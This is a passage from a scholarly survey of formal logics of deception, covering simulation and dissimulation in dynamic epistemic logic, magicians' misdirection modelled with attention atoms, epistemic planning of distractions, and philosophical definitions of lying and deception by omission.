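The definition of verbal dissimulation has a worse problem, because nobody can ever satisfy it. Suppose a believes p and b believes ¬p, as the first two clauses require. Then a can truthfully tell b that p. Because p contradicts what b believes, the announcement leaves b in the empty belief state, where b believes everything, including ¬p. The last clause rules this out, so it contradicts the first two.

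The reduction axioms lead to the same result:

```
    ⟨tell+(p)⟩ B_b ¬p
↔   B_a p ∧ B_b [tell+(p),f] ¬p
↔   B_a p ∧ B_b ( p → ¬B_a p )
```

When b believes ¬p, she also believes that if p is true then a does not believe it, because p is false at all her accessible worlds. So whenever the first two clauses hold, the last one fails, which leaves only the visual alternative of Dis.

The clause could be true if a could correct b's belief without destroying her other beliefs, as the plausibility models of belief revision allow. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) considers this kind of repair but prefers a paraconsistent logic, in which a person can hold contradictory beliefs about one matter without believing everything. The contradiction would then affect only b's beliefs about p. But if she kept her old belief in ¬p alongside the new one, verbal dissimulation would still be impossible,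 because the clause requires her to give up the old belief.

### Why the corollary fails

Icard and Fervari's proof of the proposition is correct, but the two implications are trivial because their conclusions are true in every situation, whether or not a can simulate anything. After a truthful announcement of p, b can access only worlds where p is true, so she cannot consistently believe ¬p. After a genuine showing of p, she does not observe ¬p. These facts about honest actions do not connect simulation with dissimulation.

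The corollary is false. The verbal part of the proposition contains the clause ¬B_b ⊥, which excludes the empty belief state, but the definition of Dis does not contain it. A model with two worlds shows the problem. Suppose agent a put the coin down heads up and is no longer looking at it. The coin looks tails up to agent b, and b believes that it is.

| World | Coin | What a observes | What b observes | Accessible to a | Accessible to b |
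|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, actual | Heads | Nothing | Tails | w | v |
| v | Tails | Nothing | Nothing | v | v |

If h means that the coin is heads up, all the conditions of the corollary hold at w. The performer, a, believes h. If she said "tails", b would still believe ¬h, and b's beliefs would remain consistent, because at v the coin is tails up and a believes that it is. So Sim_a ¬h is true, and b already believes and observes ¬h.

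But Dis_a h is false. Visual dissimulation requires a to observe heads, and she observes nothing. Verbal dissimulation is impossible for anyone. The model satisfies all of DLM's conditions on belief and observation, so it is a genuine counterexample. (At v, b observes nothing, which means that she is unaware of her own observation at w. Letting her observe tails at v too would not affect the result.)

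Adding the missing clause to the definition would rescue the corollary:

```
B_a p ∧ B_b ¬p ∧ ¬⟨tell+(p)⟩ ( ¬B_b ⊥ ∧ B_b ¬p )
```

The proposition shows that the last clause of this version is always true, so verbal dissimulation reduces to B_a p ∧ B_b ¬p. The corollary then holds. If a counts as simulating because she believes p, she also counts as verbally dissimulating p, and if she counts as simulating because she observes p, she also counts as visually dissimulating p. But dissimulation then covers every disagreement, so two people arguing openly about a coin would each count as hiding something from the other.

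The corollary also puts the addressee's mistake at the wrong time. It requires b to believe and observe ¬p in the present situation, before any lie or bogus showing takes place. Icard and Fervari explain this condition as ensuring that the simulation succeeds, but success has to be a fact about the situation afterwards. A better statement puts it after the action:

```
[show-(¬p)] ( p ∧ o_a p ∧ o_b ¬p )
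```

After a performs a bogus showing of ¬p, p is still true, a still observes p, and b observes ¬p. This is valid in DLM because it follows directly from the precondition and postconditions of e. Every bogus showing therefore results in visual dissimulation in Icard and Fervari's sense.

The corresponding principle for lies is also valid:

```
[tell-(¬p)] ( B_a p ∧ B_b ¬p )
```

These two principles express what Icard and Fervari wanted from the corollary. When the magician makes the coin appear to be somewhere else, the spectators end up wrong about where it is.

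The published definitions also reverse Bell and Whaley's asymmetry. If p is true and a dissimulates it, then a observes p, which is enough for her to count as simulating ¬p. So in DLM, hiding a truth always implies showing something false, but the converse does not always hold.

### Hiding that leaves nothing to see

A spectator looking at the magician's closed left hand can see neither that it holds the coin nor that it is empty. In DLM, the atoms for her observing that the coin is in that hand and for her observing that it is not should therefore both be false. Dis requires the second to be true, so it applies only when the addressee observes the opposite of the truth. It leaves out most of what Bell and Whaley call masking, including a good deal of camouflage. When a submarine sails undetected beneath a merchant ship, for example, the enemy observes neither its presence nor its absence.

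If o_b p means "it looks to b as if p", then a bird that scans a tree trunk and sees bare bark where there is really a moth plausibly does observe that no moth is there, and Dis could be defended on that basis. But this defence doesn't help with the closed hand, which does not look empty. In the French Drop, the fake pass makes the coin appear to have left the hand, and the palming only keeps the coin out of sight.

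DLM's general language can represent this kind of hiding with an action the four types do not include. In the simplest version, a puts a cup over the coin in full view of b. There is one event, which both agents know is happening:

| | Event "hide" |
|---|---|
| Precondition | ⊤ |
| Effect on the coin | None |
| Effect on what b observes | o_b h and o_b ¬h both become false |

The reduction axioms show that this event does not affect b's opinion about the coin:

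```
[hide] B_b h   ↔   B_b [hide] h   ↔   B_b h
```

If she saw heads and believed it before the cup went on, she still believes it afterwards. As in the fellow magician's case, the precondition has to be ⊤ so that the event itself reveals nothing about the coin.

*A Logic of Revelation and Concealment*, by van der Hoek, Iliev and Wooldridge, provides a precedent for such actions. In it, each agent perceives some of the variables that describe the world. But in logics that derive all knowledge from what agents currently see, such as the one by Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, b would no longer know which side of the coin is up after it was covered. DLM keeps beliefs separate from observations, so b can remember what she saw.

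A secret version needs a second event in which nothing happens, and b takes this event to be the real one. Her beliefs therefore stay the same. If she believed that she was observing heads, she still believes it, now wrongly, but if she was never looking at the coin, the hiding doesn't affect her at all. So hiding something from a person doesn't have to give her a false belief or take away a true one.

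This creates a difficulty for describing hiding by its result. The natural description is:

```
p ∧ o_a p ∧ ¬o_b p
```

The formula is true when p is true, a observes p, and b does not. It covers both the closed hand and the fake pass, because by Obs an addressee who observes ¬p does not observe p. Every bogus showing makes the formula true, but it can also be true when b observes nothing false. This is the asymmetry Bell and Whaley describe. However, the formula is also true if b is just looking out of the window.

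A coin under a cup differs from a coin that b is ignoring because she would not see it even if she looked. To express this, let c mean that the coin is covered, and let hide make c true. Then add an action of looking with three events, exactly one of which can happen at any world:

| Situation | What b observes after looking |
|---|---|
| c is true | Nothing |
| c is false and the coin is heads up | Heads |
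| c is false and the coin is tails up | Tails |

If the coin is heads up and covered, b observes nothing when she looks at it, whereas she observes heads if it is uncovered and she has just been looking elsewhere. A merely possible action is appropriate here, unlike in the definition of simulation, because whether something is hidden depends on what people could see.

### Recording what someone did

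Even this does not show who covered the coin, or whether anyone did, since it might have rolled under the cup by accident. Definitions of simulating and hiding have to refer to actions that someone has performed, but DLM's formulas describe only the present situation and what could happen next.

DLM's postconditions can supply a limited record. Let s be a new basic proposition, false everywhere at the start, meaning that a has performed a bogus showing of ¬p. The event e of show- makes s true, and f leaves it false. After the trick, s ∧ o_b ¬p is true. Before the trick, s is false, so an honest witness no longer counts as simulating anything. Since b takes f to be happening, she also falsely believes that no bogus showing has taken place, and a successful trick depends on this belief too.

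This method requires a separate proposition for each performer, action and content, and each proposition records only that the action happened. If b already observed ¬p because of an earlier illusion, s ∧ o_b ¬p would be true after a's showing even though a had not changed what b sees. With an operator for the past, a definition could require that b did not observe ¬p before the action. Neither the extra propositions nor the past operator would represent a's intentions, so a performer who accidentally created the same appearance would still count as simulating.

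### Deceiving by doing nothing

Withholding needs a record too, because the relevant fact is that a person has not spoken. It also needs a possible action, because someone who could not have told the truth is not withholding it. With t for "a has told b that p", DLM can express a simple case:

```
p ∧ B_a p ∧ ¬B_b p ∧ ¬t ∧ ⟨tell+(p)⟩ ( B_b p ∧ ¬B_b ⊥ )
```

This formula holds when p is true, a believes p, b does not, and a has not told b but could have done so successfully. For instance, a looks under the cup in full view of b and keeps quiet about what she sees. The formula requires that an honest action would inform b, whereas Dis requires that an honest action would not leave b mistaken.

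It fails when b already has a false belief, since in DLM an honest correction empties her belief state. It also fails after the secret look, because b is sure that a has not learned which side is up and so cannot consistently accept an honest report. DLM can represent people who keep others ignorant, then, but not people who leave others' mistakes uncorrected. (The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count both among their types of deception by omission.)

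*The Surprise Deception Paradox* (Icard 2024) studies deception by omission with plausibility models, which do allow corrections. Its example comes from the logician Raymond Smullyan. On the morning of April 1, 1925, Smullyan was ill in bed, and his older brother Emile promised to deceive him that day as he had never been deceived before. Smullyan waited all day and nothing happened. That night Emile pointed out that Smullyan had expected him to do something, so by doing nothing he had deceived him.

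Smullyan had expected to be deceived, and he lay awake wondering whether he had been. If he had not been deceived, then he had not got what he expected, so he had been deceived. But if he had been deceived, then he had got what he expected, so in what sense had he been deceived?

**The definition of omission.** Icard counts someone as deceived about ψ when ψ is true and he believes that it is false. The formula [⇑φ]χ means that χ is true after the person upgrades with φ, which ranks all worlds where φ is true above all worlds where it is false. Deception by commission and by omission are then:

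```
commission:   [⇑φ] ( ψ ∧ B ¬ψ )   for some φ
omission:     [⇑φ] ( ψ ∧ B ¬ψ )   for no φ
```

The second definition is meant to describe deception that results from the lack of an action. But it requires that no possible upgrade would leave Smullyan wrong about ψ. One possible upgrade is ⇑⊤, which changes nothing because ⊤ is true at every world. If Smullyan is already wrong about ψ, he is still wrong after ⇑⊤, so his mistake counts as commission. He can therefore be "deceived by omission" about ψ only if he is not deceived about ψ and nothing he might learn would deceive him about it.

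By the same definition, everyone is deceived by omission about every tautology, since no upgrade could make a person with consistent beliefs reject one. This undermines Icard's account, in which Smullyan believed that morning that Emile would deceive him only by commission. Smullyan could not consistently have believed this if everyone is always deceived by omission about something. Icard's models avoid the difficulty by labelling worlds "commission" and "omission" as if these were basic propositions, without applying the definitions.

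The informal account of what deceived Smullyan is more convincing. Hearing that his brother Emile would deceive him, Smullyan naturally assumed that Emile would do so only by some action. Icard calls this a default interpretation. In fact Emile deceived him both by an action, the announcement itself, and by doing nothing afterwards.

Icard finds two states of deception here. First, Smullyan wrongly believes that Emile will use only an action, which Icard attributes to the announcement. Second, Smullyan wrongly rejects the possibility that Emile will use both methods, which Icard attributes to Emile's later inactivity. But anyone who believes that Emile will use only an action already believes that he will not use both. The announcement therefore created both false beliefs at once, and Emile's inactivity did not change them.

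An adequate definition of omission could start from a case in which Smullyan has a false belief, and Emile knows this and could correct it, but does not. In a plausibility model the correction is available, but the model does not record that Emile never offered it.

Icard's solution to Smullyan's puzzle does not depend on how omission is defined. A person is deceived about a particular proposition, and is deceived in general if there is at least one such proposition. If Smullyan was deceived, he was right to expect it, so he was not deceived about whether he would be deceived. He could still have been deceived about something else, and he was wrong about how Emile would deceive him.

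The other half of Smullyan's reasoning is valid. If he believes that he is deceived about something but is not, then that belief is false, so he is deceived. This refutes only the assumption that he is not deceived, and no contradiction remains once he accepts that he is.

Emile also promised something new, and Icard compares this with the surprise examination paradox. A teacher announces a surprise exam for one day next week. The students rule out the last day, since by then they would expect the exam, then the day before, and so on until no day is left. They are then surprised when the exam takes place.

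In Icard's version, the three possible days become three methods: only an action, only an omission, or both. If Smullyan has ruled out the first two, he must expect the third, so it cannot surprise him. Similar reasoning eliminates the others. Icard concludes that Emile's announcement should have failed, and that it succeeded only because Smullyan interpreted it by default as a promise of an action.

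The models support this conclusion, but through a fourth possibility, that Emile does not deceive Smullyan at all. Icard leaves this possibility out of the comparison with the exam but includes it in the model of Emile's explanation. In that model, after Smullyan gives up both "only an action" and "only an omission", he finds "both" and "not at all" equally plausible. He does not believe that Emile used both methods, so he can be surprised to learn that Emile did.

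If Smullyan had taken the announcement literally, as a promise to deceive him somehow, he would have ranked "not at all" lowest and could then have reached "both" by elimination. The default interpretation prevented this. He understood only that Emile would do something, so when Emile did nothing, it seemed quite possible that there had been no deception.

Emile did not lie on the traditional definition, since he believed what he said. Icard classifies the announcement as veridical deception, which means deceiving by telling the truth. Smullyan's false conclusion also made the announcement true.

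## Misdirection as control of attention

Magicians usually use "misdirection" to mean steering attention. Icard and Fervari open their paper with a definition by the conjuror S. H. Sharpe, who says that misdirection deflects attention "for the purpose of disguise". But none of DLM's four actions deflects attention. A bogus showing works whether or not the addressee is watching, and an observation atom does not specify whether she attends to what she observes.

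### What magicians steer

*A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) uses "misdirection" more broadly and classifies techniques by the mental process they affect. To discover how a trick works, a spectator has to perceive what the magician does, remember it, and reason about it correctly. A magician can interfere with any of these processes.

The magician Blackstone interfered with perception when he had a technician chase an escaped duck. While the audience watched the chase, someone else took the remaining ducks out of their box. Memory is vulnerable because people reconstruct events from fragments, so they can misremember even what they saw clearly. A magician can mislead spectators' reasoning by planting a false solution. In the Egg Bag trick, the performer pretends to sneak an egg under his arm. The spectators think they know where it is,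 so they pay little attention to the bag, which has a secret compartment.

Most perceptual misdirection works by controlling attention. A magician can influence what people attend to, when they attend, and how much attention they have to spare. If he promises that a coin will vanish on the third tap of his wand, everyone watches the coin, and he makes the wand vanish instead. Just after a joke, few people are watching closely. A volunteer busy counting face cards misses what happens elsewhere. Some perceptual misdirection doesn't depend on attention, as when the magician turns sideways so that his body hides his pocket.

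*Problems with the mapping of magic tricks*, a reply to the taxonomy, objects that it merely rearranges "remarkably fuzzy concepts" and is no more natural than its rivals. The Egg Bag trick gives this objection some support, because its false solution affects both reasoning and attention. But the examples still show how much DLM leaves out. Its agents reason perfectly, and none of its formulas describe what they remember. Attention is the easiest omission to fix, because logicians had already developed logics of attention.

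### Attention atoms

In *Announcements to Attentive Agents* (2016), Thomas Bolander and colleagues gave each agent a single attention atom, a proposition that is true if she attends to everything that happens and false if she attends to nothing. An attentive agent believes whatever anyone announces, even a falsehood, while an inattentive agent thinks nothing has happened and keeps her earlier beliefs.

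One atom per agent is too crude to model the best-known experiment on inattention. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes between basketball players. A person in a gorilla suit walked through the middle of the game, and about half the viewers didn't notice. These viewers attended closely to the passes but not at all to the gorilla.

Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, use one atom per agent and proposition, where att_b p means that b is paying attention to whether p. In their logic an event can reveal only what is true, so an attentive agent always gets the right answer, and a single atom can cover both p and ¬p. DLM needs two observation atoms.

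An event may reveal several facts at once, and two principles determine what each agent takes to be happening:

- **Attentiveness:** if she is attending to whether p, she thinks that the event reveals the truth about p. She also learns that she was attending to it.
- **Inertia:** if she is not attending to whether p, she thinks that the event reveals nothing about p.

In the example, Ann watches the video without knowing what it contains. The video reveals p ("there are 15 passes") and g ("a gorilla walks past"), but Ann attends only to p. Afterwards she believes p and still has no opinion about g. She also thinks that her friend Bob has no opinion about g, although Bob has seen the video before and is watching for the gorilla. Throughout, Ann believes that she is attending to everything. The logic allows this because it doesn't require agents to be right about their own attention.

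Real viewers often go further and conclude that there was no gorilla, since they assume they would have noticed one. Belardinelli and Bolander represent this with default values. If Ann's default for g is ¬g and she isn't attending to whether g, she believes that an event with ¬g in its precondition is happening, and so comes to believe that there is no gorilla. With defaults, inattention can give her a new false belief, whereas under Inertia it can only leave her ignorant or preserve a belief she already has.

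Defaults give implausible results when they conflict with what an agent already believes. Suppose a friend has told Ann about the gorilla and she believes him, but she still gets absorbed in counting. The event she takes to be happening requires ¬g, which is false at all her accessible worlds, so she ends up with an empty belief state. A real viewer would surely keep believing her friend or start to doubt him.

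The printed reduction axiom for belief also needs a correction. For each subset S of the revealed propositions, it has a conditional that if the agent attends to exactly the propositions in S, then she believes whatever she expected to hold after a revelation of those alone. The axiom joins these conditionals with "or". But at any world she attends to exactly one such subset, so the conditionals for all the others are true because their "if" clauses are false. The right-hand side is then always true, and the axiom would imply that everyone believes everything after any revelation. The soundness proof considers only the subset the agent actually attends to, so Belardinelli and Bolander clearly intended "and".

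### Putting the conditions on the arrows

These action models are large because each event specifies which facts it reveals and which agents are attending to each fact. With two facts and two agents, the definition gives 25 events. Belardinelli and Bolander shorten the description by writing the events and arrows as formulas, but the model stays the same size.

In *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)*, Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025) encode attention in the arrows between events rather than in the events themselves. Each arrow from an event e to an event g has two formulas, a source condition and a target condition. The source condition must be true at the world where e happens, and the target condition must be true at the world where the agent thinks g is happening. If either is false, the arrow creates no link between those two worlds.

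Two events are then enough to reveal p to any number of agents. In one, the event reveals p. In the other, nothing happens. Each agent i has three arrows:

| Arrow | Source condition | Target condition |
|---|---|---|
| From "p is revealed" to itself | att_i p | att_i p |
| From "p is revealed" to "nothing happens" | ¬att_i p | ⊤ |
| From "nothing happens" to itself | ⊤ | ⊤ |

The first arrow expresses Attentiveness, and its target condition is the reason that an attentive agent learns she was attending. The second expresses Inertia.

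Belardinelli and colleagues prove that this model has the same effect as the older one and that its size grows linearly with the number of agents. Any ordinary action model with the same effect needs at least 2ⁿ events for n agents. For ten agents, that is at least 1,024 events instead of two. Turning an ordinary action model into an edge-conditioned one increases its size at most linearly, since it only requires adding ⊤ to both ends of each arrow. The two kinds of model are equally expressive.

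The saving applies only to the number of agents. The new model still has one event for every subset of the revealed facts, so revealing ten facts takes 1,024 events regardless of how many agents are watching.

They also give a complete set of axioms. Only the one for belief differs from the usual reduction axioms:

```
[A,e] B_b ψ   ↔   pre(e) → ( χ → B_b ( χ' → [A,g] ψ ) ),
                  for every arrow of b's from e to an event g,
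                  with source condition χ and target condition χ'
```

Here the conditionals are joined by "and", as they should be.

The other generalisation makes attention an operator that applies to any formula, including formulas about other people's beliefs and attention. A magician can attend to whether a spectator is attending to her left hand, and a listener can attend to what one person says about the coin while ignoring what another says. In the main example, Ann is now assessing a job applicant. Her report leaves out part of the CV, and an AI agent infers that she overlooked that part.

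At each world, every agent has a set of formulas that she attends to. The logic puts no restrictions on these sets, so an agent could attend to "p and q" but not to "q and p". Modellers can add restrictions as axioms, for instance that an agent who attends to a conjunction also attends to both of its parts, or that agents are always right about what they attend to.

### Palming a coin in plain view

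In both papers, events reveal facts to people who are or are not paying attention, but no event changes what anyone attends to. To model attentional misdirection, such an event is essential. Belardinelli and colleagues say that postconditions are trivial to add to edge-conditioned models, and an attention atom can then change like any other basic proposition. (If attention is an operator, events would also have to change the sets of formulas.)

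Suppose the performer a holds up a coin at the fingertips of her left hand, and the addressee b is watching it. Let d mean that the coin is on display there. The starting model has one world, w, where d, att_b d and o_b d are all true. Both agents believe all of this.

First, the performer asks b a question and looks her in the eye. The event model for this step has two events. In the real one, att_b d becomes false, and in the other, nothing happens. Agent b takes the second to be the real event, because people rarely notice their attention drifting. She still believes, correctly, that the coin is on display, and her only mistake is to think that she is watching it.

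Then the performer slips the coin into her palm without covering the movement. The action model is:

| | Event e: the coin goes into the palm | Event f: nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | d | ⊤ |
| Effect on the coin | d becomes false | None |
| Effect on what b observes | o_b d becomes false and o_b ¬d becomes true | None |
| Where b's arrows lead | To e if att_b d is true, to f if it is false | To f |

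As before, the arrow from e to itself also has the target condition att_b d. The performer always knows which event is happening.

Since b is no longer attending to the coin, she takes f to be happening. The result is:

| Stage | Coin | What b attends to | What b observes | What b believes about the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On display | The coin | It is on display | It is on display |
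| After the question | On display | The performer's face | It is on display | It is on display |
| After the palming | In the palm | The performer's face | It is not on display | It is on display |

At the end, b has a false belief but no false observation. If we think she can't observe anything about a hand she isn't attending to, event e can make both observation atoms false instead. She then observes nothing about the coin, so she still has no false observation.

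The axiom for belief shows how the outcome depends on attention:

```
    [palm,e] B_b d
↔   d → ( att_b d → B_b ( att_b d → ¬d ) )
      ∧ ( ¬att_b d → B_b d )
```

The last line covers the distracted addressee, who believes afterwards that the coin is on display if and only if she believed it before. The line above it covers an attentive addressee. If she considers it possible that she is watching a coin on display, the formula inside B_b is false at one of her accessible worlds, so she doesn't keep the old belief. Without the question, the same movement would have shown her where the coin went.

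These final beliefs are like those in the example where the performer turns over a coin unnoticed. In that example, the modeller stipulated that the addressee takes nothing to be happening, whereas here this follows from where her attention is, which the performer can change.

The trick is almost the reverse of a bogus showing:

| | Bogus showing (show-) | Palming after a distraction |
|---|---|---|
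| The coin | Stays as it was | Moves |
| The addressee's observation | Becomes false | Stays accurate |
| Her belief about the coin | Changes to match the appearance | Stays as it was |
| Her attention | Makes no difference | Decides whether the trick works |

Icard and Fervari thought that misdirection requires an addressee who is wrong about what she observes. No addressee is wrong in this way in the French Drop, but in the palming, b believes that she observes the coin on display when she does not.

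A stage performance of the French Drop needs both kinds of misdirection. Kuhn and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Peter Lamont and Richard Wiseman, note that a pass that looks unnatural arouses suspicion, draws attention to itself and gets the magician caught. In DLM, a fake pass never fails in this way. Conditional arrows would allow it to fail, because a spectator attending to the left hand would believe that the fake pass was happening, not a genuine transfer, and would go on believing that the coin is in the left hand. DLM would also need a separate event for her, since the existing one makes everyone observe the coin in the right hand.

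If the performer then draws b's attention back and reveals that the coin is gone, b ends in the empty belief state, like the spectator at the end of the French Drop. Belardinelli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using plausibility models instead.

### Actions that change who is watching

Planning researchers had already represented distraction as an action. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) defines a language called mA+, later renamed mA*, in which a modeller writes down what each action requires, what it changes and who notices it. An agent may be fully aware of an action, aware that it is happening but not of what it reveals, or oblivious. An agent's level of awareness can depend on facts that other actions change, so one action can distract an agent from another.

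In the running example, agents A, B and C are in a room with a locked box that contains a coin. Only A has the key. She wants to find out which side of the coin is up and wants B to know that she has found out, without C suspecting anything. For each agent, a basic proposition represents whether she is looking at the box. Distracting her makes it false, and signalling to her makes it true. A can therefore distract C, signal to B, open the box and peek inside.

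At the end, A knows how the coin lies. B has seen her peek, so B knows that she knows, but not which side is up. C still believes that none of them knows. The peek has made this belief false, as in the secret look under the cup, but mA+ adds the step that makes the look secret from C.

Baral and colleagues complained that dynamic epistemic logic had not connected the state of the world with who observes an action. Conditional arrows, which make this connection, were first used by Bolander, with source conditions only, in *Seeing Is Believing* (2018), which models false-belief tasks such as the Sally-Anne test. His conditions concern whether one agent observes another's actions. While Sally is in the room, she observes what Anne does. Once she has left, her arrow from "Anne moves the marble" leads to "nothing happens", so she still believes the marble is in the basket.

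*Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011), an earlier treatment of the Sally-Anne test, shows why the arrows matter. Anne either moves the marble or leaves it, and Sally, who is outside, cannot tell which, so she ends up not knowing where the marble is. That is reasonable for someone who knows that Anne might move it, but a false-belief task requires Sally to have a false belief about its location. The paper's logic could not have given her one in any case, because it is a logic of knowledge.

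### Planning a distraction

Bolander and Andersen mainly study *epistemic planning*, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a given state of knowledge to a desired one. The states are models of possible worlds, the actions are action models, and product update gives the result of each step. The planner can work from one agent's point of view, in which case an action is available only if it can happen in every world that agent considers possible. Bolander and Andersen use knowledge for simplicity but say that most of the framework would work equally well for belief.

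Applied to the coin at the performer's fingertips, such a search can discover the need for a distraction. Suppose the performer has only two actions, the question and the palming, and this goal:

```
¬d ∧ B_b d ∧ ¬B_b ⊥
```

The performer wants the coin off display while b consistently believes that it is still there. A planner that tries shorter plans first finds that neither asking the question nor palming the coin is enough alone. The question leaves the coin on display, and if she palms the coin at once, b sees it go. The only two-step plan that works is to ask the question and then palm the coin. The search would find the same plan if the performer were unsure whether b was watching, because palming at once would fail in one of the worlds she considers possible.

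Icard and Fervari suggest epistemic planning with a "potentially bogus goal" as future work, but with DLM's actions there would be less to plan, because show- normally produces the false belief in a single step. Planning becomes interesting when a trick can fail and an earlier action can prevent the failure.

Bolander and Andersen prove that this kind of planning is decidable for a single agent. It is undecidable for several agents, though a systematic search will find a plan if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever. In 2015, the only system Baral and colleagues knew of that could handle everything in their coin-box example was DEMO, a modelling system. Bolander, Lasse Dissing and Nicolai Herrmann have since implemented epistemic planning for robots that work with people (2021).

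Belardinelli and Bolander also consider a helpful robot. A doctor treating an injured person doesn't notice that a fire has broken out. In the model with defaults, she believes that there is no fire, and the robot beside her can work out that she believes this and warn her. To do so, the robot needs the same model of her attention that a magician would use to misdirect her.

A plan also captures the purpose of an action, which the resulting model lacks. After the palming, no formula distinguishes a performer who asked her question to distract b from one who asked out of curiosity and then took advantage of b's distraction. The plan includes the question because the performer could not reach the goal without it.

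## Deception as causing a false belief: the philosophical definition and its logic

An action model does not record what the performer intends, but most philosophers make intention part of the definition of deception. James Mahon surveys their definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Several come from Thomas Carson's book *Lying and Deception* (2010). Combining two of Carson's, person a deceives person b about p if and only if:

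- p is false, and b comes to believe p or goes on believing it;
- a causes this;
- a does so intentionally;
- a does not believe p.

Philosophers have disputed all four conditions.

### The four conditions

"Deceive" is a success verb, so without a false belief there is no deception. The prisoner in Sartre's story lies about where his comrade is hiding, but he does not deceive his jailers about it, because what they come to believe is true. (He presumably does deceive them about his own beliefs, since they take him to believe what he said.)

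The false belief need not be new. Chisholm and Feehan also count an act as deception if, without the act, the other person would have given up a false belief. In the example of the secret look under the cup, the addressee went on believing that the performer did not know how the coin lay. She would have kept that belief if the performer had never looked, so the look did not sustain it. But she would have given it up if the performer had looked openly. Whether the secret look passes the test therefore depends on whether we compare it with an open look or with no look at all. The larger dispute about this condition is whether causing someone to lack a true belief is enough for deception.

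The causal condition requires the belief to result from something the deceiver did, but some causes seem to be the wrong kind. Suppose Andrew operates on Ben's brain, and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England. Mahon argued in 2007 that this is not deception, because Andrew has given Ben no evidence. If Andrew instead convinces Ben by writing a book that purports to prove that vampires exist, he does deceive him. Carson offers definitions both with and without a requirement of evidence. Reviewing Carson's book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon concedes that the brain operation should at least be a candidate for deception.

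Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, challenges the same condition by introducing a category of manipulation that causes false beliefs without being deceptive. If such cases exist, intentionally causing a false belief is not sufficient for deception. Action models don't help draw these distinctions, because they specify which event the addressee takes to be happening but not whether she has evidence for it.

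Without the condition on intention, a white object that looks red under a coloured light would deceive people, and so would a speaker whose ambiguous words were misunderstood. For example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan accept that people can deceive others unintentionally. Carson and many others do not, and Carson uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs, intentionally or not.

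Carson's last condition, that the deceiver does not believe p is true (¬B_a p), is weaker than the traditional one, that she knows or believes p is false (B_a ¬p). The argument for weakening it relies on cases like that of Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, Michael seems to have deceived her. Mahon does not find such cases compelling, but they matter for the logic of lying because only the weaker condition allows a person to deceive by bluffing.

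### Lying and deceiving

On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Lying and deceiving overlap, but neither includes the other.

| | Lying | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need a statement? | Yes | No. Someone can pack a bag, as if leaving on holiday, to catch a thief |
| Must the person believe the statement is false? | Yes | No. Asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, Mary replies that he has been ill for a fortnight. He has, but she had a date with him last night |
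| Must it be aimed at the person spoken to? | Yes | No. Two criminals can discuss an invented pick-up on the telephone because they think the FBI is listening |
| Must it succeed? | No. A child who says she has no homework has lied even if nobody believes her | Yes |

A statement in this sense requires conventional signs, such as words, semaphore or a nod. An unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring is not making a statement, so she is not lying, though she may well deceive people. By the same reasoning, the fake pass in the French Drop is not a lie, but it can deceive.

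Carson denies that a liar must intend to deceive. His example is a witness to a murder who testifies that he did not see the defendant do it, because he fears the defendant will kill him. The witness needs to give this testimony but doesn't need anyone to believe it. In his definition of lying, Carson therefore replaces the intention to deceive with warranting a statement, which means promising or guaranteeing that it is true. But he also holds that warranting a statement normally invites people to believe it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that it is hard to see how the witness could invite the jury to believe him without intending that they do.

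### Eight types of deception

In 1977 Chisholm and Feehan proposed a much broader definition of deception. It covers four effects on a person's beliefs, and someone can either cause each effect (commission) or allow it to happen (omission). Most of these examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

| Effect on b | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | a writes the book about vampires | a lets b read a news story that a knows is false |
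| Keeps a false belief | a eats the biscuits left out for Santa Claus, so that a doubting child goes on believing | a does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | a distracts a forgetful person so that he forgets something for good | a lets someone else distract him |
| Never gains a true belief | a hides the page of the newspaper that reports an earthquake | a does not mention the earthquake |

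Chisholm and Feehan call the first two rows positive deception and the last two negative deception. Each row describes one belief before and after the act, so a dynamic logic of belief can express all four. The difference between the columns is harder to express because it depends on what a did or could have done.

If omissions count as deception and intention is not required, the definition covers many everyday situations. Someone who forgets to tell a colleague about a distant earthquake would be deceiving him. Requiring intention excludes such cases but leaves open whether an omission can ever be deceptive.

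Silence is sometimes a statement. In a Californian case from 1987, a prospective juror named Eric Luis Meza neither spoke nor raised his hand when asked certain questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, likewise allows that silence can be lying when people can construe it as communication.

Carson's example of a tax adviser is less clear. She knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money, but doesn't mention it. Carson counts this as deception because the client can expect her to mention such things, so her silence causes him to believe that he can't save any more. Mahon replies that this expectation does not show that she intends to deceive him. Both points seem right. The expectation explains how silence can serve as evidence and so cause a false belief, but she may be silent because she is too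 lazy to fill in the form, not because she intends to deceive him.

### Keeping someone in the dark

The dispute over negative deception is about whether making or keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving him. Mahon argues that someone who thinks the capital of Estonia is Riga is mistaken, whereas someone who has no idea what the capital is remains merely ignorant. He argues that keeping a person ignorant is keeping him "in the dark", not deceiving him. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. This makes them ignorant of those relationships but, on Mahon's view, does not deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan themselves admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

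Carson's book, like Icard and Fervari's paper, separates withholding information from actively concealing it. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson later treats preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as a further concept, distinct from deception.

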